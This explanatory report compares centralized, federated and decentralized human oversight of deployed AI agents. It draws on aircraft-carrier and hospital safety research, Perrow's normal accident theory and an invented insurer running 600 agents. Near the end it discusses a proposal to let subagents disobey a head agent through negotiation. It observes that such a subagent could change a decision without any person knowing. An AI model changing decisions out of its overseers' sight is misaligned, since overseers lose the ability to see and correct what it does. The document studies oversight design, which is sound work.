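# Centralized versus federated oversight of deployed AI agents

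## What oversight of AI agents involves and who in an organization can hold it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting in other systems, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies use agents in claims handling, software development and customer service, often running many at a time. Oversight means approving these agents, limiting what they may do, watching them, stopping them, investigating what went wrong and answering for the harm. An organization can give that work to one central body, leave it to the departments that use the agents, or divide it between the two. Much of the thinking relevant to this choice comes from the study of dangerous work, where researchers have long disagreed about whether authority should belong to senior leaders or to the people closest to the hazard.

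### From answers to actions

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it, so a reader usually has a chance to catch a mistake before it does any damage. An agent works in a loop, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). It plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and starts again. A language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

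The insurer Allianz has used agents in Australia since July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer who loses power for 20 hours and claims 250 Australian dollars. A planner agent starts the job, and a second agent handles data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoilage, look for a weather event that matches the claim, search for signs of fraud and work out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. All this takes less than five minutes. A chatbot could have told the customer what her policy covers, but she would have had to do the rest herself.

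A person can manage one decision at the end of each claim, but not a decision on every action of an agent that acts all day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group head whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, books meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain nothing by delegating if she reviewed every item, but if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would miss a confidential result sent to the wrong journalist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats approval of every action as impossible once the chains of action grow long, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is.

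Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Of these, people are worst at monitoring over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to odd readings. Much of the useful work is therefore done before and after the agent acts. In a large organization, the people who do that work may be far from whoever is on duty when something goes wrong.

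### Six decision rights

A decision right is the recognized power of a person or body to make one kind of decision. Oversight of an agent involves six:

- approving, which means letting an agent start work or gain new powers (approval authority);
- setting limits on the data, tools and sums of money the agent may touch, and on the cases it must pass to a person;
- watching what the agent does and judging whether it is in order;
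- stopping the agent at once, without asking a superior (stop authority);
- investigating a failure and ordering changes;
- answering for harm, to superiors inside the organization and to customers, courts or regulators outside it.

The last item, answering for the agent, is more a duty than a right. It belongs in the list because anyone who has this duty has a strong claim to a say in the other five.

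Different people in an organization can hold these rights. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a group-wide board that advises top management on AI, common principles that bind every use within their scope, and a register of every use. Claims handlers review the cases in which the food-spoilage agents point towards a rejection. The extent of human involvement also varies by product. In German pet insurance, software processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025. These are the company's own descriptions of its design. They mention designated people who can intervene but do not specify where in the company those people work or who may switch an agent off altogether.

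*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the leading AI laboratories, but it applies the same two questions to any hospital or factory that uses AI: who inside can stop an agent that is already running, and who answers for having approved it? The paper calls for a named person in each role, because responsibility can be lost among the members of a committee. Its example of a stop authority far from the top is the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to halt the factory without being punished. The managers who approved the line keep their authority to approve it, but workers have the authority to stop it.

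Some means of oversight come from outside the organization. Under the Singapore document, developers should build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask for human input, and the companies that deploy the agent should choose how to use them. A company can therefore have full authority to stop an agent but still depend on its supplier for the means to do so.

A formal right may also be of little use in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists an overseer's competence, authority and responsibility separately, and any of them can be missing. An employee may be responsible for watching an agent but lack the power to halt it, or have that power but not know enough to tell when to use it. Investigation can also be difficult when an error involves more than one agent. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an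 accurate request that omits the departure city, and a booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office. The result is a business-class fare from the wrong airport. An investigator with access to only one of the two agents would find little wrong with it.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, two terms that regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. Control is meant to prevent failures. It is operational and happens before or during an operation, through measures such as a sandbox that keeps a program away from live systems, a programmed limit, or a person who has to confirm a step. Oversight is meant to detect and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid the next one. It happens after the operation or at the level of policy and governance,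 through measures such as an audit of the logs, an appeal to a human reviewer, or a system for reporting near misses.

Oversight and control overlap when oversight is supposed to be preventive. An alarm for unusual behaviour is preventive only if somebody can act on it, and acting on it is control. The distinction also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the system if it consists of the line alone, but she is a control within the system if it includes her. Manheim and Homewood accept this and ask only that managers state which description they are using.

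They call control and oversight together supervision, which covers the same ground as oversight in the broad sense of the six rights. In their narrower vocabulary, limits built into the software and the power to stop an agent are control, while investigating is oversight. Approval is a governance decision and so belongs with oversight, although it prevents harm only if the agent cannot start without it. Watching becomes control when the watcher can also intervene. The distinction is useful for reading organization charts. For example, a head office that only receives a monthly report on every agent has oversight in the narrow sense but no control.

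Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a different distinction, between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so. The choice between central and local oversight is about institutional control, and it matters little if the system cannot be stopped.

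### Centralized, federated and fully decentralized arrangements

The terms for dividing such powers are older than AI agents. In *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, Weill (2004) surveyed 256 enterprises in 23 countries to find out who made their main decisions about information technology. He distinguishes a decision right from an input right, which is a say in a decision that someone else makes, and gives political names to the ways of allocating decisions. In a monarchy, senior executives or senior IT managers decide for the whole enterprise. In a feudal arrangement each business unit decides for itself, and in an anarchy each user does. In a federal arrangement the centre and the units decide together. One company can mix these arrangements. For example, IT managers might settle the technical architecture while unit heads choose their own applications.

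Weill found that firms leading on profit tended to centralize these decisions, while firms leading on growth tended to decentralize them. His data came almost entirely from chief information officers and concerned business performance, so they do not show which pattern is safer. But his method of asking who has the right to make each decision applies well to agents.

Oversight is centralized when a central function holds most of the six rights. A central function is a body with authority over agents in every unit, such as a safety office, a risk department or an AI council. Frontline units, the teams or departments that use the agents in their daily work, may still have input. Oversight is fully decentralized when each unit holds all six rights over its own agents and no common rules apply across units. It is federated when units hold defined rights under common rules that the central function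 sets.

This last definition differs from Weill's federal pattern, in which both levels take part in the same decision. He thought that pattern was probably the hardest to use, because enterprise leaders and unit leaders see things differently and have to bargain. Divided powers reduce the bargaining by giving each decision one owner, but they also raise the question of who may change the division. If the centre can withdraw a unit's stop authority with an e-mail, the unit keeps that authority only as long as the centre allows it.

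"Federated" has two other meanings in discussions of AI. Reid and colleagues use "federated governance" for an arrangement in which several organizations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. They use "singular governance" when one company governs all the agents involved, however it divides the powers internally. Someone inside a company can ultimately order any of its agents shut off, but when agents work across organizational boundaries, no organization can do that to another's agents. In federated learning, several devices or institutions jointly train one model while each keeps its own data, which has no bearing on who may stop an agent.

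### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties of a system affect how well any of these arrangements can work. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow illustrates it with a person trying to get to an interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys end up behind a locked door, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the bus drivers are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and had a backup, but the person misses the interview because of how the mishaps combine, not because of any single one.

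Parts of a system are tightly coupled when they depend on each other so closely, with so little slack or time, that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The management scholar András Tilcsik gives the example of Thanksgiving dinner. The date is fixed, there is one turkey, and most homes have one oven, so a cook who ruins the turkey cannot ask the guests to come back next week. In *The paradox of progress*, Tilcsik contrasts this with spaghetti on a weeknight, which is loosely coupled because the cook can make the sauce a month early and freeze it.

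A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Tilcsik's example of coupling without complexity is an old-fashioned dam, where a failure would flood everything downstream but the keeper could walk out and see whether the gate was moving. Perrow worried about systems with both properties. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he explains that complexity lets failures interact unexpectedly and coupling lets the effects cascade. His theory holds that such systems will sometimes fail however hard everyone tries to prevent it.

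### An insurer with 600 agents

An invented insurer illustrates the choices. It has 40 units, including motor claims, household claims, underwriting and complaints. Each unit runs 15 agents, for a total of 600, all on one shared language model. The agents read documents, check cover, write to customers, update records and pay small claims. This scale is plausible, since Allianz had more than 900 AI uses on its internal register in March 2026, though a registered use is not the same as an agent.

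If each agent handles 30 items an hour and a person needs one minute to check an item, checking everything would take 300 people working without a break. Neither the centre nor the units will do that, so the insurer has to decide who checks what. The table shows one way the six rights could be divided under each arrangement.

| Right | Centralized | Federated (one possible split) | Fully decentralized |
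|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Central function | Central function for agents that pay out money, units for the rest | Each unit |
| Set limits | Central function | Central function sets the maximum, units may go lower | Each unit |
| Watch | Central function | Units watch their own agents, central function watches for patterns across units | Each unit |
| Stop | Central function | Each unit can stop its own 15, central function can stop all 600 | Each unit, its own 15 only |
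| Investigate | Central function | Units, except where a failure touches more than one | Each unit |
| Answer for harm | Head of the central function | Unit head for the agent's work, head of the central function for the common rules | Unit head |

Suppose an agent in motor claims misreads a letter and notes on a customer's record that she has moved abroad. An agent in household insurance reads the record and cancels her home cover. Nobody designed a link between the two agents. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose, but that agents can encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code. Such unplanned interactions make a system interactively complex. If the cancellation takes effect within seconds, the system is also tightly coupled. Holding every cancellation overnight would loosen the coupling but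 not reduce the complexity. And because all 600 agents share a model, many units could make the same mistake on the same day. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause.

The motor-claims handler is well placed to notice that the note is wrong because she knows the customer's file, but she cannot see the other 39 units. The central function can see cancellations rising across the company but may not know what a normal motor claim looks like. One position, which grew out of studies of organizations that run hazardous operations with very few serious failures, would let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank. Another would give a strong central safety authority the final word. A third would have the centre write the rules and the units run the agents, while Perrow's followers doubt that any structure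 removes the danger. These positions differ on whether those who know the work or those who can see the whole company should have the power to act when agents can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and faster than people can confer. They also differ on whether any arrangement can give an organization both advantages.

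## The case for leaving decisions to the people closest to the work

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that ran dangerous technology but rarely had a serious accident. Perrow had recently argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to fail sometimes, and the researchers wanted to know how some organizations seemed to avoid failure. They studied air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The Navy has a steep hierarchy and can enforce orders in ways no civilian employer can, but the researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailors could halt all flying. They came to believe that such arrangements helped explain the good safety record.

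### On the flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise through training off California and across the Pacific. A senior officer told them to picture San Francisco airport shrunk to one short, rocking runway crewed by 20-year-olds, with aircraft landing and taking off at the same time among live bombs. Half of the officers left every year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. The work was so complex that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task.

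The ship was often run by the book, with formal orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected, but not during flight operations. Events on the deck can happen too fast for anyone to appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranked sailor there has the authority and the duty to suspend flying at once if he sees a danger. His superiors may review and even criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right.

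The rule against punishment makes sense because a needless halt wastes a few minutes and some fuel, while a missed hazard can destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. Suppose the missed hazard is a thousand times worse. A sailor should then halt flying whenever he thinks the chance of real danger is above one in a thousand. Most halts on such slight evidence will be false alarms, although each was the right decision given what he knew. If the Navy punished false alarms, sailors would wait until they were sure, and by then it might be too late to prevent an accident.

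This right only covers stopping. People from many units work out the next day's flying by arguing in person and by phone, and a superior gives a direct order only in the rare cases when they cannot agree. Each officer resists demands that would make his unit less safe and presses other units for what his unit needs. According to Rochlin and colleagues, rank still matters because it is stable and everyone knows everyone else's, which leaves less room for rivalry.

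An aircraft carrier's arresting gear uses cables to catch a landing aircraft by a hook on its tail. The crew has to set four engines for the weight and speed of each aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may listen to the settings over the communications net, ready to react if anything sounds wrong.

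By April 1987 the Enterprise had taken 250,000 arrested landings. That required about a million arresting gear settings, four for each landing, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced deck officers and chiefs estimated that the whole US fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. The Navy did not document wrong settings that were corrected in time, so these figures show how rarely a mistake got past everyone who was checking, but not how often individuals made mistakes. Extra checkers help only if they do not all miss the same thing. The four teams could all make the same mistake only if the tower gave them the wrong instruction, and the Navy had put further checks there.

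### Three modes of authority

Air traffic control had a similar record. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, report about 75 million aircraft handlings a year without a collision between aircraft that controllers were tracking and directing by radar. They also describe how the same people in these organizations work under three different patterns of authority as the situation changes, sometimes within one day.

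Most of the time these organizations work in the routine mode. Staff follow standard procedures, and superiors pass orders down the ranks without seeking much comment from below. An observer who visited only at such times would see an ordinary bureaucracy.

The high-tempo mode starts when workload rises, for example when many aircraft have to land in a short time, and nobody has to announce it. People then defer less to rank and more to skill. On a carrier, chief petty officers, senior enlisted sailors with long experience in one specialty, advise commanders and steer lieutenants who formally outrank them. In a radar room, colleagues gather behind a busy controller to help keep watch, and supervisors help rather than command. People talk more, ask how things are going and argue about what to do. When the rush is over, the ordinary hierarchy returns.

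The emergency mode begins with a specific event, such as a fire on the flight deck. Each person then takes up a role that the organization assigned in advance and the crew has rehearsed many times. On La Porte and Consolini's account, staff have the most freedom when work is fast but still under control. In an emergency they mostly follow these rehearsed roles, because there is no time to negotiate over who does what. Popular accounts of this research often differ, describing frontline staff as improvising in a crisis.

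A later study of two nuclear-powered carriers, *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, also found that the way people made decisions changed often, and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. It connects the changes to features of the task, such as its technical complexity and how much people depend on each other, and to whether people feel accountable for the result. One officer described the different arrangements to Rochlin and colleagues as overlays on the ship's formal organization that vary with the job.

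The three modes complicate the choice between central and local oversight. A company could give its central function authority over agents on an ordinary day and shift more of that authority to the units when agents are busy and problems are coming in quickly. For this to work, everyone has to recognize which mode applies. A controller can see traffic building up on a screen, but a claims handler at the insurer with 600 agents may not notice that agents in other units have suddenly become busy.

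### Shared premises, local decisions

Letting so many people decide for themselves could cause disorder, with one sailor stopping what another had just started. In an article on culture's role in safety, the organizational theorist Karl Weick argued that before an organization can safely let people decide locally, it has to centralize the premises of their decisions, meaning the assumptions, priorities and vocabulary with which they approach a problem. People acquire these premises through training and shared experience. Those who share them tend to make compatible decisions even when they cannot consult one another, and their decisions resemble those their superiors would have made.

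Under this arrangement, the centre keeps much of its power but uses it earlier. It trains people, decides what counts as a danger, and shows by its reactions whether it means what it tells them. If a captain punished a sailor for one honest false alarm, every sailor who heard about it would weigh that when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, draws his examples from air traffic control and NASA. He argues that as technology grows more complex, the people who run it need to become more complex too, so that together they can notice everything that might go wrong. He recommends better communication, suitable delegation and praise for reliable work, which otherwise gets little notice because nothing happens. He also recommends telling stories about past failures, which teach people what a system can do and how others coped.

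Researchers saw much of this on the carriers. They described the written procedures as a book of historical errors. The procedures listed actions that had ended badly but gave little guidance on running the whole operation well. Sailors learned that from each other, partly through sea stories they carried from ship to ship as they changed jobs. Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to a gigantic school where nearly everyone was teaching and learning at the same time.

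Shared premises are also dangerous, because if everyone has learned the same wrong assumption, everyone will overlook the same problem and local judgement will give no protection. High turnover on the carriers partly remedied this. New officers arrived with new ideas, old chiefs defended tradition and experience, and the two argued over details that a more settled crew would have stopped noticing. The researchers thought that stable, unchallenging work was a major threat to reliability because it makes people complacent.

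### The five principles

In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five principles. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later summarized them for AI researchers, and the descriptions below largely follow Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff report all mistakes and study near misses, and they treat a long run without trouble as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
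- Reluctance to simplify. People with different training examine the same event, so that the organization does not settle too early on one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing and checks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise handling surprises, including the improvisation of responses for which no procedure exists.
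- Deference to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

Dietterich keeps the original name of the last principle, "under-specification of structures". Under this principle, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of anomalies spread through the organization instead of following a fixed path upwards, in the hope that they reach someone who understands them. According to a summary published by Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, decisions move to the people with the expertise to make them, especially when work is fast.

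The principle of deference to expertise bears most directly on who should oversee agents, and it does not always favour the frontline. The insurer's motor-claims handler is the expert on one customer's file, but if the same mistake appears in twelve departments on the same morning, the person who knows most about it may be an engineer in the central function who understands the shared model. The principle would then move the decision towards the centre. It rules out decisions by someone who has the rank but not the knowledge, at either level. It also requires people to know who the expert is, which is easier on a ship than in a company with 40 departments.

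The principles describe organizations that the researchers picked for their good records. To show that the practices made these organizations safe, the researchers would also have needed to study similar organizations with bad records and find the practices missing. Rochlin and colleagues said that their research was far from complete, particularly in comparisons with other organizations.

### The conditions behind the record

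The Berkeley researchers tied these results to several conditions. They did not claim that any organization could get the same results by giving junior staff more authority.

The people in charge understood their technology well. Carriers changed their equipment continually but cautiously. Operators of sophisticated radar systems still logged data with grease pencils, and the Navy generally changed a way of working only after a unit had shown an improvement at sea. La Porte and Consolini stress that such organizations cannot rely on learning by trial and error, because the first serious error may end the operation.

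The organizations also had spare capacity. A ship had no room for extra people, but most officers and many senior sailors knew several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency. Some units also normally worked below capacity so that they could take on the tasks of a unit that had failed. A manager looking for savings might see this spare capacity as waste.

People broadly agreed on goals. Officers of the same rank competed for good ratings, but each benefited if the whole ship did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. Everyone tried to fly as much as possible within safety limits, which the researchers acknowledged would change in wartime.

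Finally, training never stopped, and cutting it increased risk. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation before deployment. The crew had to finish its training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers also suspected that a compressed exercise had contributed to another accident, in which the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. The same ship had set its arresting gear a million times without losing an aircraft. A crew can be extremely reliable at one task without being equally reliable at another, and the navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck. Roberts thought the freedom to call a halt would have helped on the bridge too.

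Critics have also argued that air traffic control and aircraft carriers were more loosely coupled than the Berkeley group thought. A company that deploys AI agents cannot assume that any of the four conditions holds.

An organization that meets the conditions may later stop meeting them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses an explanation by Shrivastava and colleagues of how high-reliability research and Perrow's theory can both be right. Over the years, staff find quicker ways to do their work, and local practice drifts from written procedure. This does little harm while the parts of the organization don't depend closely on each other. Then a special mission or an unexpected incident forces them to work tightly together, and they discover that their local habits no longer fit. High-reliability research describes the organization before this drift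 has gone far, and Perrow's theory describes what can happen afterwards. The drift is a serious problem for Weick's argument because local decisions are compatible only while people share the same premises.

### What happened when hospitals copied the practices

Hospitals have tried harder than almost any other organization to copy these practices, and their results can be measured because they count deaths, infections and errors. They are also a useful test because they differ from carriers. Doctors, nurses and managers train separately, and a nurse who interrupts a senior surgeon takes a bigger risk than a sailor who stops a launch. In *Doing No Harm*, Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick argue that models of safety culture had been too simple for health care, and they give a fuller account of how leaders and staff build such a culture.

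Some of the evidence is encouraging. *The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units of 13 hospitals about behaviour that matches the five principles, such as discussing mistakes and drawing on each other's expertise. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. This is a correlation, and well-run units may be better at both the behaviour and preventing harm. Reported errors are also a difficult measure, because a unit preoccupied with failure should report more of its errors, which would hide some of the benefit.

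Cincinnati Children's Hospital went further and tried to change its whole culture. It trained staff in preventing errors, made leaders responsible for safety and investigated serious events more thoroughly. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething, Goudie and colleagues, 2012) reports that serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, and the average time between them rose from about 19 days to 55. But the study compared one hospital before and after several simultaneous changes, with no comparison hospital, so it can't show which change mattered or how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

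Two programmes against infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins, show why the comparison matters. In Michigan, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tested a short checklist together with a rule much like the deck hand's, under which staff were to stop a doctor who was not following the checklist, except in an emergency. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* reports that the average infection rate across 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The study had no control group.

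England then copied the programme and introduced it in stages, so that researchers could compare trained units with those still waiting. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *Matching Michigan*, found that infections in adult intensive care fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. However, the decline did not speed up after the training, and the researchers concluded that it was probably part of a wider improvement already under way in English hospitals. A before-and-after study would have credited the programme with the whole reduction.

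The most direct trial of letting frontline staff call for help without permission found no clear benefit. In many hospitals, a nurse worried about a patient has to go through the patient's own doctors. With a medical emergency team, any member of staff can call the team directly if a patient meets certain criteria or causes concern. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team or carry on as before. Staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams, against 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

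Part of the explanation may be that staff in the trial called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The hospitals had given everyone the right to call, but had perhaps not built the habits and confidence people needed to use it. Defenders of the high-reliability position can reasonably reply that the hospitals copied a rule without the culture behind it. But if every disappointing result is put down to missing culture, no result could count against the theory, and a company that wants to adopt the rule still does not know what else it needs.

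### From crews to AI systems

In 2018, before companies had today's kind of agents, Dietterich reasoned that a human organization deploys every AI system, so the people and software together have to be reliable in dangerous uses. The US Navy had already given him a precedent. It adopted high-reliability practices for its Aegis ships, which carry an automated defence system, after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board.

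Dietterich concluded from this that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. A police force could still use the system safely if people had time to check every alarm. An officer alerted by a body camera during an armed confrontation does not have that time, so the system could be unsafe there even if it were equally accurate.

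Dietterich also wanted AI systems to take part in these practices. They should look for anomalies and near misses, detect when a task exceeds their expertise, and pass problems to the right person. More controversially, they should monitor the human team for overconfidence and inattention, and have the power to halt operations when they detect either. This would give a machine the deck hand's authority, which the carrier rule would allow only if false alarms did little damage. A program that halted surgery by mistake could do serious harm.

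Williams and Yampolskiy draw a different practical conclusion from the same research. They accept that high-reliability organizations keep policy and culture central while leaving decisions local. But in their guide, they ask designers to rate an AI component for coupling and complexity, and if the combined risk is medium or higher, they advise reducing complexity and adding centralized control in and around the component. Even a robot vacuum cleaner meets that threshold. The advice is also hard to reconcile with their own summary of Perrow, in which centralization reduces complexity but tightens coupling. Central control could therefore lower one source of risk while raising the other, and the guide gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

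A more recent proposal applies the principles inside a group of agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, treat such a group as a small organization, with a head agent that hands out tasks and subagents that carry them out. For agents that write software, they suggest a counterpart to each of the five principles:

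| Principle | Proposal for coding agents |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Give the highest reward when the whole program runs successfully, and little or none for single steps |
| Reluctance to simplify | Run an operation, for example in a terminal, before committing the change |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents examine the critical parts of the code, for example by debating them |
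| Commitment to resilience | Assign a separate agent to find and correct bugs |
| Deference to expertise | Let subagents disobey the head agent through negotiation, especially when a task is unsafe or they lack the tools for it |

Some of these translations are loose. A carrier crew preoccupied with failure studies its near misses, but an agent that is rewarded only for a working program has no particular reason to report that it nearly produced a broken one. Xian and colleagues offer the table as a possible implementation and did not test it.

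They do give a general standard for such a test. An organizational principle H is worth adopting for a system S if it improves the system's average performance R over a set of tasks, compared with a baseline principle H₀:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

This is a sensible way to compare two designs for everyday work, but it is less suited to work that requires high reliability. The average can rise even as rare disasters become more frequent, unless disasters are scored as enormous losses in R and the tasks include enough of the situations that lead to them. At the Navy's estimated rate of one serious error in a million settings, a test with 10,000 trials would most likely produce none.

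The proposal to let subagents disobey is the closest to the flight deck rule, but it may lack two things that made that rule work. First, the deck hand is useful because he stands somewhere else and sees something that the officer in the tower does not. Subagents that run on the same model as the head agent and get their information from it may have no independent view to offer. Second, the deck hand may only stop the work, and his superiors then judge whether he was right. A subagent that negotiates over its instructions could also talk the head agent into a different action, and unless a person reviews the exchange, nobody outside the group would know that the subagent had changed the decision.

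## The case that no structure removes the risk of accidents in complex systems

Perrow's normal accident theory gives reason to doubt that any organization, however well it trains its people, can run every kind of technology safely. It also contains the best-known argument that some systems need central and local authority at the same time but cannot fully have both.

### Why some accidents are normal

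The argument starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Perrow (2001) writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article restating his theory, that faults can lie in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. People know this, so they add safeguards such as backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures.

However, small failures can combine and get past safeguards that would have caught each one alone, as in Perrow's example of the missed interview. Nobody can check every combination beforehand. The invented insurer's 600 agents form 179,700 possible pairs and almost 36 million possible groups of three. Most of these would never interact, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

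Perrow regards an accident as a property of the system when tight coupling lets such failures spread. He calls the accident normal for that reason, not because it happens often.

The theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. Perrow separates these system accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more common and are preventable. He counts the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal among the preventable accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in each case. An organization can therefore avoid most accidents by taking more care, but on Perrow's account some risk will remain.

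### The centralization dilemma

In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top of the organization see the state of the whole system. Someone in one part has no time to try a remedy and find out what it does elsewhere. People have to carry out a prescribed response at once, which requires central command.

Interactive complexity calls for decentralized authority. Only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures, and they need the freedom to investigate and depart from the instructions. A system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled needs centralized and decentralized authority at the same time, which Perrow thought difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to achieve.

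He placed industries on a grid by coupling and complexity. In a linear system, the opposite of a complex one, parts affect each other in an expected and visible order. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant is complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another. The table gives the structure that suits each combination of coupling and complexity.

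| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Centralized (dams, rail transport) | Contradictory demands (nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft) |
| Loosely coupled | Either (post offices, most manufacturing) | Decentralized (universities, research firms) |

A dam can be run centrally because its failures are familiar and the response has to be quick. University departments can deal with surprises themselves because there is time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a dean's mistaken decision. A post office has familiar problems and time to deal with them, so its managers can choose central or local control.

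Perrow found that organizations running complex, tightly coupled systems usually leaned too far towards central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He granted that immediate central responses had advantages and saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign. A software engineer's essay, *Can software learn from nuclear power?*, describes the same tendency in large online services, where operations are often centralized and complex failures then go unnoticed or misdiagnosed for hours.

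The carrier crews seem to be a counterexample, since they used both hierarchy and local judgement, but they used them at different times, as the work changed. When a fire broke out, they followed rehearsed roles. Rehearsed roles suit tight coupling, but they depend on someone having imagined the emergency beforehand. The dilemma is hardest to escape when a failure moves too fast for discussion and is too unfamiliar for the rehearsed response to work.

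Dividing the decision rights also helps only up to a point. A central function could set limits in advance and leave diagnosis to the units. But during a failure, someone still has to choose a response, and that person needs both the local detail and a view of the whole system.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The plant had two loops of water. The first carried heat from the reactor to the second, where the water turned to steam and drove the turbine.

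A plumbing fault stopped the pumps in the second loop. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left the valves on the pumps' pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor's loop rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The valve appeared to be shut because a light in the control room showed only that the command to close had been sent. All this took 13 seconds, according to Uptime Institute's *Solving the Issue of Complex Systems Failure* (2023).

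Three of these four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow thought the staff could easily have handled any of them separately. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. Steam bubbles in the reactor's loop pushed up the water level at the gauge, so there seemed to be too much water when there was too little. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had learned to do when there seemed to be too much water. More than half the core melted. Perrow believed all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

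The accident supports the first half of the dilemma well. The operators had a standard response they could apply at once, but it was designed for a different situation. The accident supports the second half less well. The operators on shift were as close to the equipment as anyone could be and had two hours to think, yet it took a newcomer to understand the problem. Being close to the equipment may be necessary for understanding an unexpected problem, but it was not enough here.

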